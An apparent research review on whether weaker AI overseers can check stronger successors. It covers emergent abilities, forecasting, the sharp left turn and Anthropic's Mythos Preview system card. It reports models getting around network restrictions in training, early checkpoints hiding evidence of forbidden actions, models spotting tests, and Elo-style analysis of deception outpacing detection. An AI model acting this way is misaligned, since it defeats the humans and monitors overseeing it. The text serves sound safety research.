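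Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, the apparent jumps became smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also examined the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these claims relied on one of two all-or-nothing scores, either an exact match with the right answer or a multiple-choice mark of 1 or 0. They also produced apparent emergence in image models by choosing a strict enough score.

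Wei and colleagues had already considered a version of this objection. They found that even among models too small to score above chance, the larger ones assigned more probability to the right answers. But they thought strict scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require a long string of correct steps.

Later evidence partly supports them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared performance with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On two sets of exam questions, accuracy began to climb once the loss fell below a certain point. Two smoother scores, based on the probabilities the model gave to the answers, began to improve at the same point. One of these was the Brier score, which had removed the jumps for Schaeffer and colleagues on other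 tasks, so a smoother score removes some jumps but not all.

### What the overseer faces

Even where the measurement objection is right, it helps forecasters more than overseers. A forecaster who tracks accuracy per step can predict the rise from 90% to 95% to 98%, but an overseer has to deal with whatever whole tasks the successor can complete.

Suppose sabotaging a piece of code takes 30 correct steps, from choosing a place for the flaw to keeping every later answer consistent with it. An overseer that gets 90% of such steps right would succeed about 4 times in 100. If it used its own attempts to estimate the danger from a successor that gets 98% right, its estimate would be too low by a factor of 13.

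Shah and colleagues, whose safety strategy for Google DeepMind relies on smooth progress, largely concede this point. They cite Schaeffer and colleagues as evidence for smooth progress, but add that people often care about the all-or-nothing result, which may not be predictable from the smooth one. They also suspect that researchers may find the smooth measure only after the ability has appeared on the natural one. For some tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests, there is no obvious smooth measure.

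However, the successor in this example slips up in 45% of its attempts. If every slip exposed it, it would complete five acts of sabotage undetected only 5% of the time. An unreliable deceiver is dangerous mainly when one success is enough, or when the overseer doesn't recognize a slip as evidence of deception.

### Luck in training

Models of the same size can perform differently depending on their random seeds, the numbers that set a network's starting state and the order of its data. The debate about scoring usually overlooks this and treats each size as having one level of performance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times with different seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters: runs that could handle the longer numbers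 and runs that could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. But most researchers train only one model at each size, so they see a leap when a run from the failing cluster is followed by one from the successful cluster.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measure of error. They argue that the jump in an individual model is real, but the probability of getting a model that has made the jump changes smoothly.

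They found the same pattern in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final layers and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the model scored near zero in some runs because it never learned to answer in the required format, while in others it matched or beat guessing. A model three times as large matched or beat guessing in every run. Learning an answer format is a modest ability, so this is better evidence about how skills appear in general than about dangerous skills.

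Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models during ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, some small models never succeeded, while all the runs at the two largest sizes did. The successful runs learned the task abruptly and at different times. The jump came when the model learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to. When the researchers copied 16 of these attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump, that version could do the task too.

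In a chain of overseers, a successor can therefore have an ability its overseer lacks even if the two are the same size and learned from the same data. If 20 abilities are near their thresholds, and each model has an independent 50% chance of learning each one, the successor and overseer will on average each have five abilities that the other lacks. Larger models learn any given ability more reliably, so an old ability is safer to rely on than a new one. All of these experiments used small models, because training a leading model hundreds of times would cost far too much.

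### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Researchers can give useful warning of an emergent ability if they already know what to look for. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds. The ability studied was copying a pattern from earlier in the text, which depends on a component called an induction head. A simpler component, which attends to the previous word or symbol, forms first. This precursor's formation time predicted the order in which the models gained the ability almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.977) and gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. The training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the change was already under way.

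Howe then committed to the forecasting rule before testing it on two new set-ups, one with a wider network and one with a different artificial language. In 19 of 20 runs, the ability appeared within the predicted interval. In further experiments, the warning time changed with the training settings, but the precursor consistently formed after about 84% of the training steps it took for the ability to appear. If the precursor forms at step 5,000, for example, the ability should appear at around step 5,930.

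The same work shows how an alarm can mislead. Howe designed a language in which the precursor was useful for another purpose, and trained ten models that could not develop the copying ability. The alarm went off for all ten. A second version of the alarm, which also required an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour, gave no false alarms. Howe limits the claim to small models and to named abilities whose precursors researchers understand. To use this method to anticipate skill at deceiving reviewers, an overseer would need to know the precursor of that skill and think to look for it.

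Forecasts across many tasks are less encouraging. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that, more often than not, performance on a particular task doesn't follow a predictable law as models grow, even when the training data stay the same. Sometimes it falls, shows no trend or improves abruptly. A trend that is predictable in one set-up may disappear in another. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) review this literature and put the share of tasks that scale reliably as low as 39%. They conclude that well-chosen scores reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it.

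Lourie and colleagues also rely on the finding that two models have the same abilities if they learned from the same pretraining data and predict text equally well, whatever their size or design, and even if nobody could have listed those abilities beforehand. This would help the chain, because a developer could compare an overseer and its successor by their loss, a single number that measures how well each predicts text. But a successor is supposed to be better, so equal loss is a special case. Where an ability has a tipping point, a small difference in loss can put the two models on opposite sides of it. Developers also often change the data between models, and experiments by Zhao and colleagues cast doubt on how fully loss determines a model's abilities.

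Strict scoring explains many but not all reported jumps, and the thresholds that Wei and colleagues described depend partly on luck. As of late 2026, researchers can forecast loss and broad averages fairly well, but they can forecast a single ability only in favourable cases, such as when they know its precursor.

### DeepMind's case for approximate continuity

Shah and colleagues rely on an assumption they call approximate continuity, which is that general capabilities don't jump while computing power, data and research effort grow gradually. It doesn't require every ability to be predictable. It also sets no limit on progress per year, because AI systems might do much of the research themselves. If the assumption holds, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of AI systems and find the flaws before the next one arrives. Shah and colleagues make four claims to support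 it.

1. Large jumps are rare in any field where many people are working to improve the same measure. The work divides into many smaller problems, and a breakthrough on one of them usually leaves the others as bottlenecks.
2. Broad measures of AI have improved smoothly. In one study they cite, forecasts of broad benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute were off by up to 20 percentage points. In another, forecasts of an average over 17 tasks were within 1 point, using 20 times less compute than the model in question.
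3. Dramatic jumps on single tasks are rare. On most tasks with reported emergence, the gain is no more than 50 points. Shah and colleagues looked for jumps from chance to above 90% and found only a few, of which they name two: GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Both jumps came with roughly ten times more compute, or more.
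4. Specific arguments that future AI will jump seem weak. The one they find most compelling is that a certain level of coherent reasoning might unlock several abilities at once.

The claims about history and broad measures concern only the general gap, so the claim about single tasks matters most here. It is reassuring, but requiring a jump from chance to above 90% sets a high bar. In the 30-step example, the error rate per step would have to fall from 10% to about 0.35% for the success rate to rise from 4% to 90%. A successor that went from 4% to 55% would fall well short of that threshold, though it could already be a serious problem for its overseer. The search could also find only jumps in abilities that somebody had tested.

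Shah and colleagues accept that surprises will happen, and they consider them tolerable under three conditions:

- **Not too large:** no model goes from incapable to reliable in a single step. Severe harm usually takes a complex plan, and complex plans need reliable performance.
- **Not too frequent:** surprises are rare enough for developers to deal with each one at reasonable expense.
- **Not too general:** the jump affects a narrow ability, so that the model's other abilities remain bottlenecks.

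Developers can respond to an unexpected ability only if they notice it. Shah and colleagues expect a company's users to discover abilities that its own staff have missed. This is plausible for programming or translation, but users are much less likely to discover that a model has become good at deceiving them. A developer might also keep a model inside the company to build the next one, and then it would have no outside users to discover its abilities.

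Shah and colleagues warn that a released model could also suddenly become more capable if someone finds a better way to prompt it or connect it to tools. An overseer might therefore approve a successor whose abilities jump later. The same technique could improve the overseer too, but perhaps not by as much.

### A narrow jump in the wrong ability

The objection to the chain of overseers is to the condition that jumps in ability be narrow. This condition rests on the idea that real tasks need several abilities, so a model that suddenly excels at one will still fail for lack of the others. Whether this is true depends on which ability jumps and how good the others already are.

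Suppose that hidden sabotage requires four things, each with an independent chance of success: understanding the code, designing a flaw, predicting what the reviewer will check and keeping a consistent story afterwards. If a model has a 5% chance of predicting the reviewer and a 30% chance at each of the other three, it succeeds about 0.1% of the time. If its chance of predicting the reviewer rises to 95%, it still succeeds less than 3% of the time, so DeepMind's reasoning works well here.

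Suppose instead that the model already has a 95% chance of succeeding at each of the other three. With a 5% chance of predicting the reviewer, it succeeds at the whole task about 4% of the time. The same jump to 95% raises that to about 81%, because this one narrow ability was the only thing still holding the model back.

A successor in the chain is likely to resemble the second model more than the first, because developers want it to be good at understanding and designing code. Each generation removes more of the bottlenecks, so protection increasingly depends on the few abilities that still lag. If skill at deceiving reviewers is one of them, a jump in that skill defeats the overseer even though the jump is narrow by DeepMind's standard. Conversely, an overseer that made a narrow jump in detecting deception could stop a successor that was better at everything else.

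### The sharp left turn

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts a broad jump in ability. He expects that some team will eventually build an AI that works well far outside the situations it was trained in, and so masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training in most of them. He also expects that its good behaviour will not carry over in the same way. He calls this change a "sharp left turn".

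Soares imagines a company whose AI follows instructions in games, lets its operators take it out of a game and answers moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities start to extend to new fields, and the training that made it accept being shut down stops working, because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown. Soares thinks abilities carry over better than alignment does because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, while nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards the ones its developers want.

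Soares's main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it did so by giving them appetites for food and sex, not a wish for descendants. When people became intelligent enough to reshape the world, they kept those appetites but invented contraception. He adds that human abilities rose sharply compared with those of other animals without people redesigning their own brains. Rewriting itself is therefore only one way an AI might take a sharp left turn.

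If such a turn happened between an overseer and its successor, the chain of oversight would break there. The overseer would be far behind in almost everything, and the good record of earlier models would provide little evidence about the new one.

Critics reply that human abilities rose abruptly because of a special cause, culture. An animal learns a great deal during its life, but nearly all of it is lost when the animal dies, and genes pass on very little. Culture let each human generation keep much of what the previous one had learned, so an enormous amount of learning that would have been lost began to accumulate. The critics argue that AI developers have no comparable loss to recover, since they already use much of their computing power to train a single large model. They still think that progress could become very fast if AI systems do AI research or collect their own training data,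 but they expect these changes to be less abrupt and to leave room for experiments.

They also dispute that good behaviour carries over less well than ability. It is often easier to know what one wants than how to achieve it. Someone who has no idea how to create a plague can still be firmly against plagues, and an AI that learned this preference from people could keep it after becoming more capable than them.

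Some defenders of the sharp left turn accept much of the criticism about evolution and base their case on a particular kind of learning. People propose ideas, judge which ones are sound and build on those, often with no outside authority to confirm their judgement. Mathematicians worked this way for centuries before computers could check proofs. An AI that could do the same in every field would keep discovering options that its training had never covered, and each discovery would be a new test of its goals. These defenders allow that the change might take a couple of years rather than a single training run. Evidence from present models can't settle the question if those models still lack this kind of judgement, and their poor results on open-ended research suggest that they are still weak at it.

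A transition that took years could pass through many models, and each might be close enough in ability to the last for the earlier model to oversee it. But an AI that learns this way would go on improving after its inspection. An overseer could approve a successor that was slightly ahead and find it far ahead some months later, even if the developer had not trained a new model. The overseer would have to keep repeating its checks, which would remain reliable only if it learned about as fast as the successor.

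## How far successive models differ in practice

The experiments on luck and thresholds used small models. For leading models, the best evidence comes from the reports that developers publish when a new model succeeds an old one. Anthropic's step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview is unusually well documented. The company announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, largely because it was very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, and only for cybersecurity work.

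### Uneven gains in a single step

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a long report on the new model's abilities and safety, gives scores for both models on the same tests. The last column of the table below compares their odds of success, because a model that already scores 91% has little room to gain points. (A model that succeeds three times in four has odds of 3 to 1.)

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
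|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical olympiad proofs (USAMO 2026) | 42.3% | 97.6% | 55.3 | 55 |
| Tracing links through very long inputs (GraphWalks) | 38.7% | 80.0% | 41.3 | 6.3 |
| Harder software engineering (SWE-bench Pro) | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 | 3.1 |
| Difficult academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam, no tools) | 40.0% | 56.8% | 16.8 | 2.0 |
| Reproducing known software weaknesses (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% | 16 | 2.4 |
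| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 72.7% | 79.6% | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.3% | 94.5% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Academic questions in 14 languages (MMMLU) | 91.1% | 92.7% | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Anthropic's summary covers twelve general benchmarks, counting only the no-tools version of any benchmark reported both with and without tools. The average gain was about 20 points, with a standard deviation of 15. Some of that spread comes from tests near their ceiling, but the gains are just as uneven when measured in odds.

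The widest gap was in a cybersecurity test based on version 147 of the Firefox browser. The model received a set of known crashes, which Mozilla has since fixed, and had to turn them into working attacks on the browser's JavaScript engine. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. The system card says the formal version of the test had 250 attempts, which would make Mythos Preview's success rate 72%. The odds of success rose several hundredfold, from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding, which is close to what DeepMind's first condition for tolerable surprises rules out.

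The result is narrower than it sounds because the test left out some of the browser's normal defences and almost every successful attempt relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic's researchers removed those bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Across both versions of the test, it could exploit four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

The same step looks different on other cybersecurity tests. On CyberGym, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51%, Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview scored 83%, an increase of 16 points each time. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges on all ten tries. A perfect score shows only that the test is too easy for the model, so Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative about its best models. On one of the biology tests, Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6.

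Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. That fits the idea that a common factor underlies many abilities, but it also shows how a common factor can improve some abilities much more than others from one model to the next. An exploit requires a long series of correct moves. If it took 30 independent moves, a model with about an 85% chance of getting each one right would have roughly Opus 4.6's success rate, and a model with a 99% chance would have roughly Mythos Preview's. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the accuracy of each move.

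### Seven months ahead of trend

Anthropic had a commercial interest in presenting Mythos Preview as exceptional. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked in June whether it was, by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

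The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 became clear once researchers had harder tests of exploit development. Epoch AI found two reasons why some people had concluded that the models were about equal. Both models scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare them, and some of the results came from an early checkpoint, a version of Mythos Preview saved partway through its development. That checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, but the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

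It is much less clear whether Mythos Preview was also a leap in finding vulnerabilities. Among 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, and older models might have found many of the same bugs on that budget. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better.

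The difference matters for oversight because a successor might use exploits to break out of a restricted environment, while an overseer that reviews code needs to find weaknesses. An overseer with Opus 4.6's profile would be far behind Mythos Preview at developing exploits but perhaps not far behind at finding weaknesses. It might review the successor's code reasonably well, but it would be a poor judge of whether a barrier could contain the successor.

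### The older model's part in checking the new one

None of these scores shows that Opus 4.6 failed to oversee Mythos Preview. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 for parts of the assessment but never gave it sole responsibility for oversight.

One part was a review of Mythos Preview's behaviour during training. Tools built on Opus 4.6 summarised several hundred thousand training records and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and researchers then read a selection. The review found that the model occasionally got around network restrictions to download data that gave it a shortcut, with attempts in about 0.05% of training episodes. This is a success for a weaker overseer, although Anthropic did not know at the time how such behaviour would carry over to normal use.

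Opus 4.6 also acted as an investigator. For each model it tests, Anthropic has an AI investigator set up simulated situations that might tempt the model to misbehave, and an AI judge scores what the model does. Anthropic had previously used an older model as the investigator, partly so that no model would grade itself. But it found Mythos Preview far more effective than its predecessors at creating realistic situations and drawing out worrying behaviour, so it ran the whole audit twice, once with Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge and once with Mythos Preview examining itself.

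The two audits agreed on the overall trends, and Mythos Preview showed no sign of favouring itself. This agreement supports the weaker overseer's audit. But the exact findings differed, and the more capable investigator was the model being audited. If Mythos Preview had been hiding something, its audit of itself would have been the less trustworthy of the two.

In another case, the older model judged work that it struggled to do itself. Three AI judges, including Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, marked Mythos Preview's olympiad proofs, and Anthropic kept the lowest mark. Opus 4.6 had scored only 42% as a contestant, but as a judge it had a marking scheme that listed what a good proof should contain. This is weak evidence about Opus 4.6's ability to catch mistakes, because Mythos Preview made very few.

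People also did much of the checking. Before wider use inside the company, a team spent 24 hours running about a dozen kinds of test on an early version. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most concerning behaviour was discovered only later, during monitored use by staff. Anthropic explains that the tests included too few long, realistic tasks, that the worst behaviour was too rare to appear in a small sample, and that the one-day deadline led the team to focus on the most blatant failures. All three problems would also affect an AI overseer, even one that matched its successor in every ability.

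Anthropic judged the new model to be only somewhat better than Opus 4.6 at evading safeguards. If that is right, the new model improved less at deceiving overseers than at writing exploits, and the first of these gaps is the one relevant to oversight.

### Whether the steps are growing

One uneven step might be manageable if later steps were no larger. In online debates, defenders of the chain compare it to induction and argue that each step is small enough for the method to keep working. Some safety researchers consider this the main hope but see a large problem with it. They say that progress may be smooth but is also exponential, so the gap between successive models keeps growing.

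Whether the gap between successive models grows depends on the scale used to measure it. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", which is how long humans take on tasks that the AI completes half the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, the horizons of recent models were doubling about every 3.5 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Suppose four successive models have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The gaps grow when measured in hours (1, 2 and 4) but are equal when measured in doublings, because each horizon is twice the one before.

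Defenders of a constant gap argue for measuring it in doublings of a model's horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. If a task at the newer model's horizon is split into two equal parts, an older model with half that horizon completes each part half the time, so it finishes the whole task 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. That figure is the same at every doubling, whether the task takes two hours or two years. Critics reply that some tasks don't divide this way, and that overseeing a smarter system may be one of them. An overseer that checks each half of a plan separately could miss a flaw that depends on how the halves fit together.

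Over several decades of computer chess, hardware speed grew exponentially, by at least a hundred times per decade, while Elo ratings rose steadily, by about 400 points per decade. A 400-point lead always means odds of about 10 to 1, so equal rating gains mean equal odds against the previous player. Oversight is also a contest, so a similar rating for deceiving and detecting would be a better guide than time horizons measured in hours. Neither time horizons nor benchmark averages provide such a rating.

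On the Epoch Capabilities Index, recent steps look small and fairly even. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models runs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 144.6 points in March 2025, to GPT-5.4 Pro, with 158.6 in March 2026. The eight steps between them range from 0.3 to 2.8 points and average 1.7. The largest, from GPT-5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, is in the middle of the list. However, the uncertainty on each score is about 2 points either way, and neighbouring models often come from different companies.

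Progress within one company has been less steady. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, with many internal tests added. Progress on that version was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where the earlier period ends. The error bars are large, partly because most of the benchmarks are too easy for the new model. Anthropic credits the gain to specific advances by human researchers, not to AI speeding up its own development.

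In the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on the public index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Each company's trend looks roughly straight before and after its one change. Both changes likely came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic may have adopted later. On this reading, the steps between successive models widened once at each company and then stopped widening.

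Progress also speeds up at different times for different abilities. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration on three measures but none on a fourth, which was built from a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training may have focused on different conditions.

### A sharp acceleration in pretraining loss

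In November 2026, OpenAI released data that seem to show the steps between successive models growing quickly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its models predict text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers this loss a better guide to progress than most benchmarks. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

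Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted trend lines to these data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast, from February 2026. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A developer that used to train one model a year would now have to train one about every seven weeks to keep the drop in loss from one model to the next the same size.

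The new rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and put two years of delayed research and unused computing power to use within a few months. This would make the acceleration a one-off. Even a one-off can be enough to make the chain fail, because one overseer still has to check the model that benefits from all the delayed progress.

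Pretraining loss is an unreliable measure of the capability gap between an overseer and the model it oversees. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so doesn't affect that loss.

OpenAI's language-modeling loss fell faster than its earlier trend in 2026, but the Epoch Capabilities Index stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. The steps between successive models are therefore growing on some measures but not on others.

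### Smaller steps as a remedy

Developers have some control over the size of the capability gap between successive models. Training produces many checkpoints, and each could in principle oversee the next. A new model is also weaker than its predecessor for much of its training, so the predecessor could shape the new model's values early and then try to preserve them as the new model overtakes it.

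Checkpoints seem to be close together on broad measures. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed two pairs of scores on Anthropic's internal index that probably came from different checkpoints of the same models. The scores in each pair differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. The two versions of Mythos Preview were further apart in cybersecurity, which suggests that extra overseers between them could have split that gap into smaller ones. But with only two versions to compare, nobody can tell whether the skill grew gradually or jumped.

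A checkpoint close in ability to the model it oversees may still be untrustworthy. Anthropic found early versions of Mythos Preview less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, but all of Mythos Preview's severe incidents involved those early versions. In rare cases they took actions that they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then hid the evidence. Anthropic introduced some of its most effective training measures after these versions. Using them as overseers would have narrowed the gap in ability, but it would have meant relying on models that had hidden evidence themselves to detect when other models did so.

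The checks at each step require money and time. Anthropic's full alignment assessment took many hundreds of hours of expert work, so repeating it for ten checkpoints would take thousands. Repeating only the 24-hour review would take much less time and money, but that review missed the worst behaviour. A checkpoint from before reinforcement learning would also need extra training to be useful. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems and to be an honest assistant. More steps also mean more links that can fail, so there must be some best number of steps. Extra checkpoints also cannot divide a jump in capability that happens at a sharp threshold.

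### Testing each ability before trusting a model

A developer could instead measure the gap on every ability that matters and let an overseer check a successor only if the two are close on all of them. This addresses the objection more directly than a limit on overall scores. The Firefox test shows that it can work, because Anthropic was already testing cybersecurity, noticed the leap and restricted access to the model.

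The same case shows how such tests fall behind the models. Scores on CyberGym rose by an ordinary amount, scores on Cybench had reached the maximum, and in June 2026 Epoch AI still knew of no suitable benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. Models also increasingly recognise tests. METR's *Notes* describe a study from November 2026 in which AI investigators examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. Recent models were getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because a situation looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that can do this could behave well in alignment tests but not elsewhere.

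No test covers an ability that nobody thought of. Suppose 50 abilities matter for oversight, and each has an independent 2% chance of a large jump in any one step. At least one of them then jumps in 64% of steps. If the developer tests 40 of the abilities, at least one of the other ten still jumps in 18% of steps. People had worried about AI hacking for years before Mythos Preview, so somebody was watching when that ability improved. Nobody might be watching for a new way of misleading one particular kind of reviewer.

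### Trusting AIs only a little above the minimum

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes pausing capability increases for a while at the point where people hand over to AIs virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, dealing with outside dangers and making strategic decisions. It recommends doing this with AIs only slightly above the minimum ability needed, and probably no more capable than top human experts in the quality of their thinking. Weaker AIs are less likely to scheme against their developers, and people can oversee and control them more easily.

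The first AIs would only have to be good enough to improve the alignment and judgement of the next generation, which would do the same in turn. People could also cover for particular weaknesses. If an AI were ready for everything except strategy, for example, people could keep making the strategic decisions until a later AI was ready. This partly addresses jaggedness, provided the developer knows where its overseer is weak.

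But uneven abilities make it hard to build a model that only just meets the minimum. Besides research ability, the job requires wisdom, good strategic judgement and skill at messy conceptual work, which AIs seem to learn slowly. Suppose it needs a score of at least 60 in both programming and judgement, and that programming improves by 10 points a year and judgement by 5. A model that scores 50 in each will reach 60 in programming after one year and in judgement after two, when its programming score will be 70. The first model to meet both minimums therefore exceeds one of them, and the excess grows with the difference between the rates of improvement. Mythos Preview was uneven in this way. It wrote exploits reliably, but Anthropic thought it was nowhere near able to replace the company's senior researchers.

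Redwood Research also acknowledges that nobody knows exactly which skills the job requires. It doubts that the AIs would need to learn new things as well as top human experts do, but it isn't sure. An AI with that ability could become far superhuman in most fields by learning from much more data than any person could. If that ability were required, even an AI just capable enough for the job would be much more powerful than the plan assumes.

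### Competition

A developer that stops to test every checkpoint may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Redwood Research estimates, with a question mark beside the figure, that AIs doing this work would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks if they had a good start and about a month's lead over outside dangers. It also says a developer probably won't know how much lead it needs. Moving faster than anyone can verify might sometimes reduce the total risk, for example if a more capable system could slow down a reckless competitor.

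Agreements between developers would make small steps easier to take. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. This ties the size of a step to the quality of oversight, and each company could adopt the approach on its own.

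Anthropic sees problems with limits based on loss alone, and Lorica mentions two. First, companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment difficulties of its own. This would leave a large gap in the limit, since it would have allowed the whole improvement from GPT-4o to o3. Second, companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods and then apply them all at once, so a pause could lead to a larger step later.

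## Deception by the successor and detection by the overseer

The relevant gap is between the successor's skill at deceiving and the overseer's skill at detecting deception. Limits on loss or average scores don't control this gap. The successor's skill at detecting deception matters only later, when it becomes an overseer.

### When misleading improves and noticing does not

Suppose that both skills have Elo ratings. If the deceiver's rating is *d* points above the detector's, it gets away with a deception with probability

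1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

An overseer is rated 1500 at both deceiving and detecting deception. Its successor is also rated 1500 at detecting, but 1700 at deceiving. A copy of the overseer would fool it half the time, but the successor fools it 76% of the time, even though the successor's average rating is only 100 points higher. When the successor takes over as overseer, it still detects at 1500. If the next AI deceives at 1900, it will succeed 91% of the time.

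If every generation gained 100 points in both skills, the contest would be equally hard at every link. If every generation gained 100 points at deceiving and 50 at detecting, the deceiver's lead would grow by 50 points per link. So the objection needs evidence that deception outruns detection from one generation to the next. (Equal growth is no comfort if the first overseer already loses too often.)

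### Three reasons for approving bad work

Suppose a successor recommends an unsafe training method and the overseer approves it. The successor may have known that the method was unsafe and hidden this, which is deliberate deception. Or it may have learned to write whatever overseers approve of, and produced a persuasive argument without checking whether its claims were true. It may also have sincerely and confidently believed that the method was safe, in a field where the overseer knows too little to object.

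Researchers define deception differently. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts behaviour as deceptive, whether or not it is intentional, if it causes a false belief that leads someone to act to the system's benefit. That could include a merely persuasive argument, since training rewarded the system for winning approval. The definition excludes hallucination, where a model produces false content because it lacks ability and gains nothing from being believed. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a narrower test, counting a statement as a lie only if it is false and the speaker believes it to be false.

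These differences affect which remedies work. A lie detector checks for a mismatch between a model's beliefs and its statements, so it can catch only the first kind of failure. Testing the training method on a small model might expose all three.

### Mistakes in the overseer's blind spots

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, studied whether strong models go wrong where their weak supervisors can't see it. They trained a weak model on 4,000 human judgements about which of two answers was less harmful. The weak model then labelled another 4,000 pairs, and they trained a stronger model on those labels. In a second version, they also gave the stronger model a conflicting goal, using either a direct reward for harmful choices or examples that favoured helpfulness.

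The conflicting goal made the strong model fail on some pairs it would otherwise have judged correctly. Yang and colleagues defined a deception score as the share of these new mistakes that were on pairs known to the strong model but not to the weak one. They counted a pair as known to a model if the model, when trained on human labels, gave the right answer at least 75% confidence.

In Yang and colleagues' first experiments, which used models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, the scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. Scores increased with the strong model's capability and decreased with the weak model's. Some of the increase is expected, because a stronger model has a larger region of knowledge that its supervisor lacks, so even randomly placed mistakes would fall in that region more often. Yang and colleagues checked this with one weak model, GPT-2-XL, and found that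 the score grew faster than the region did. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

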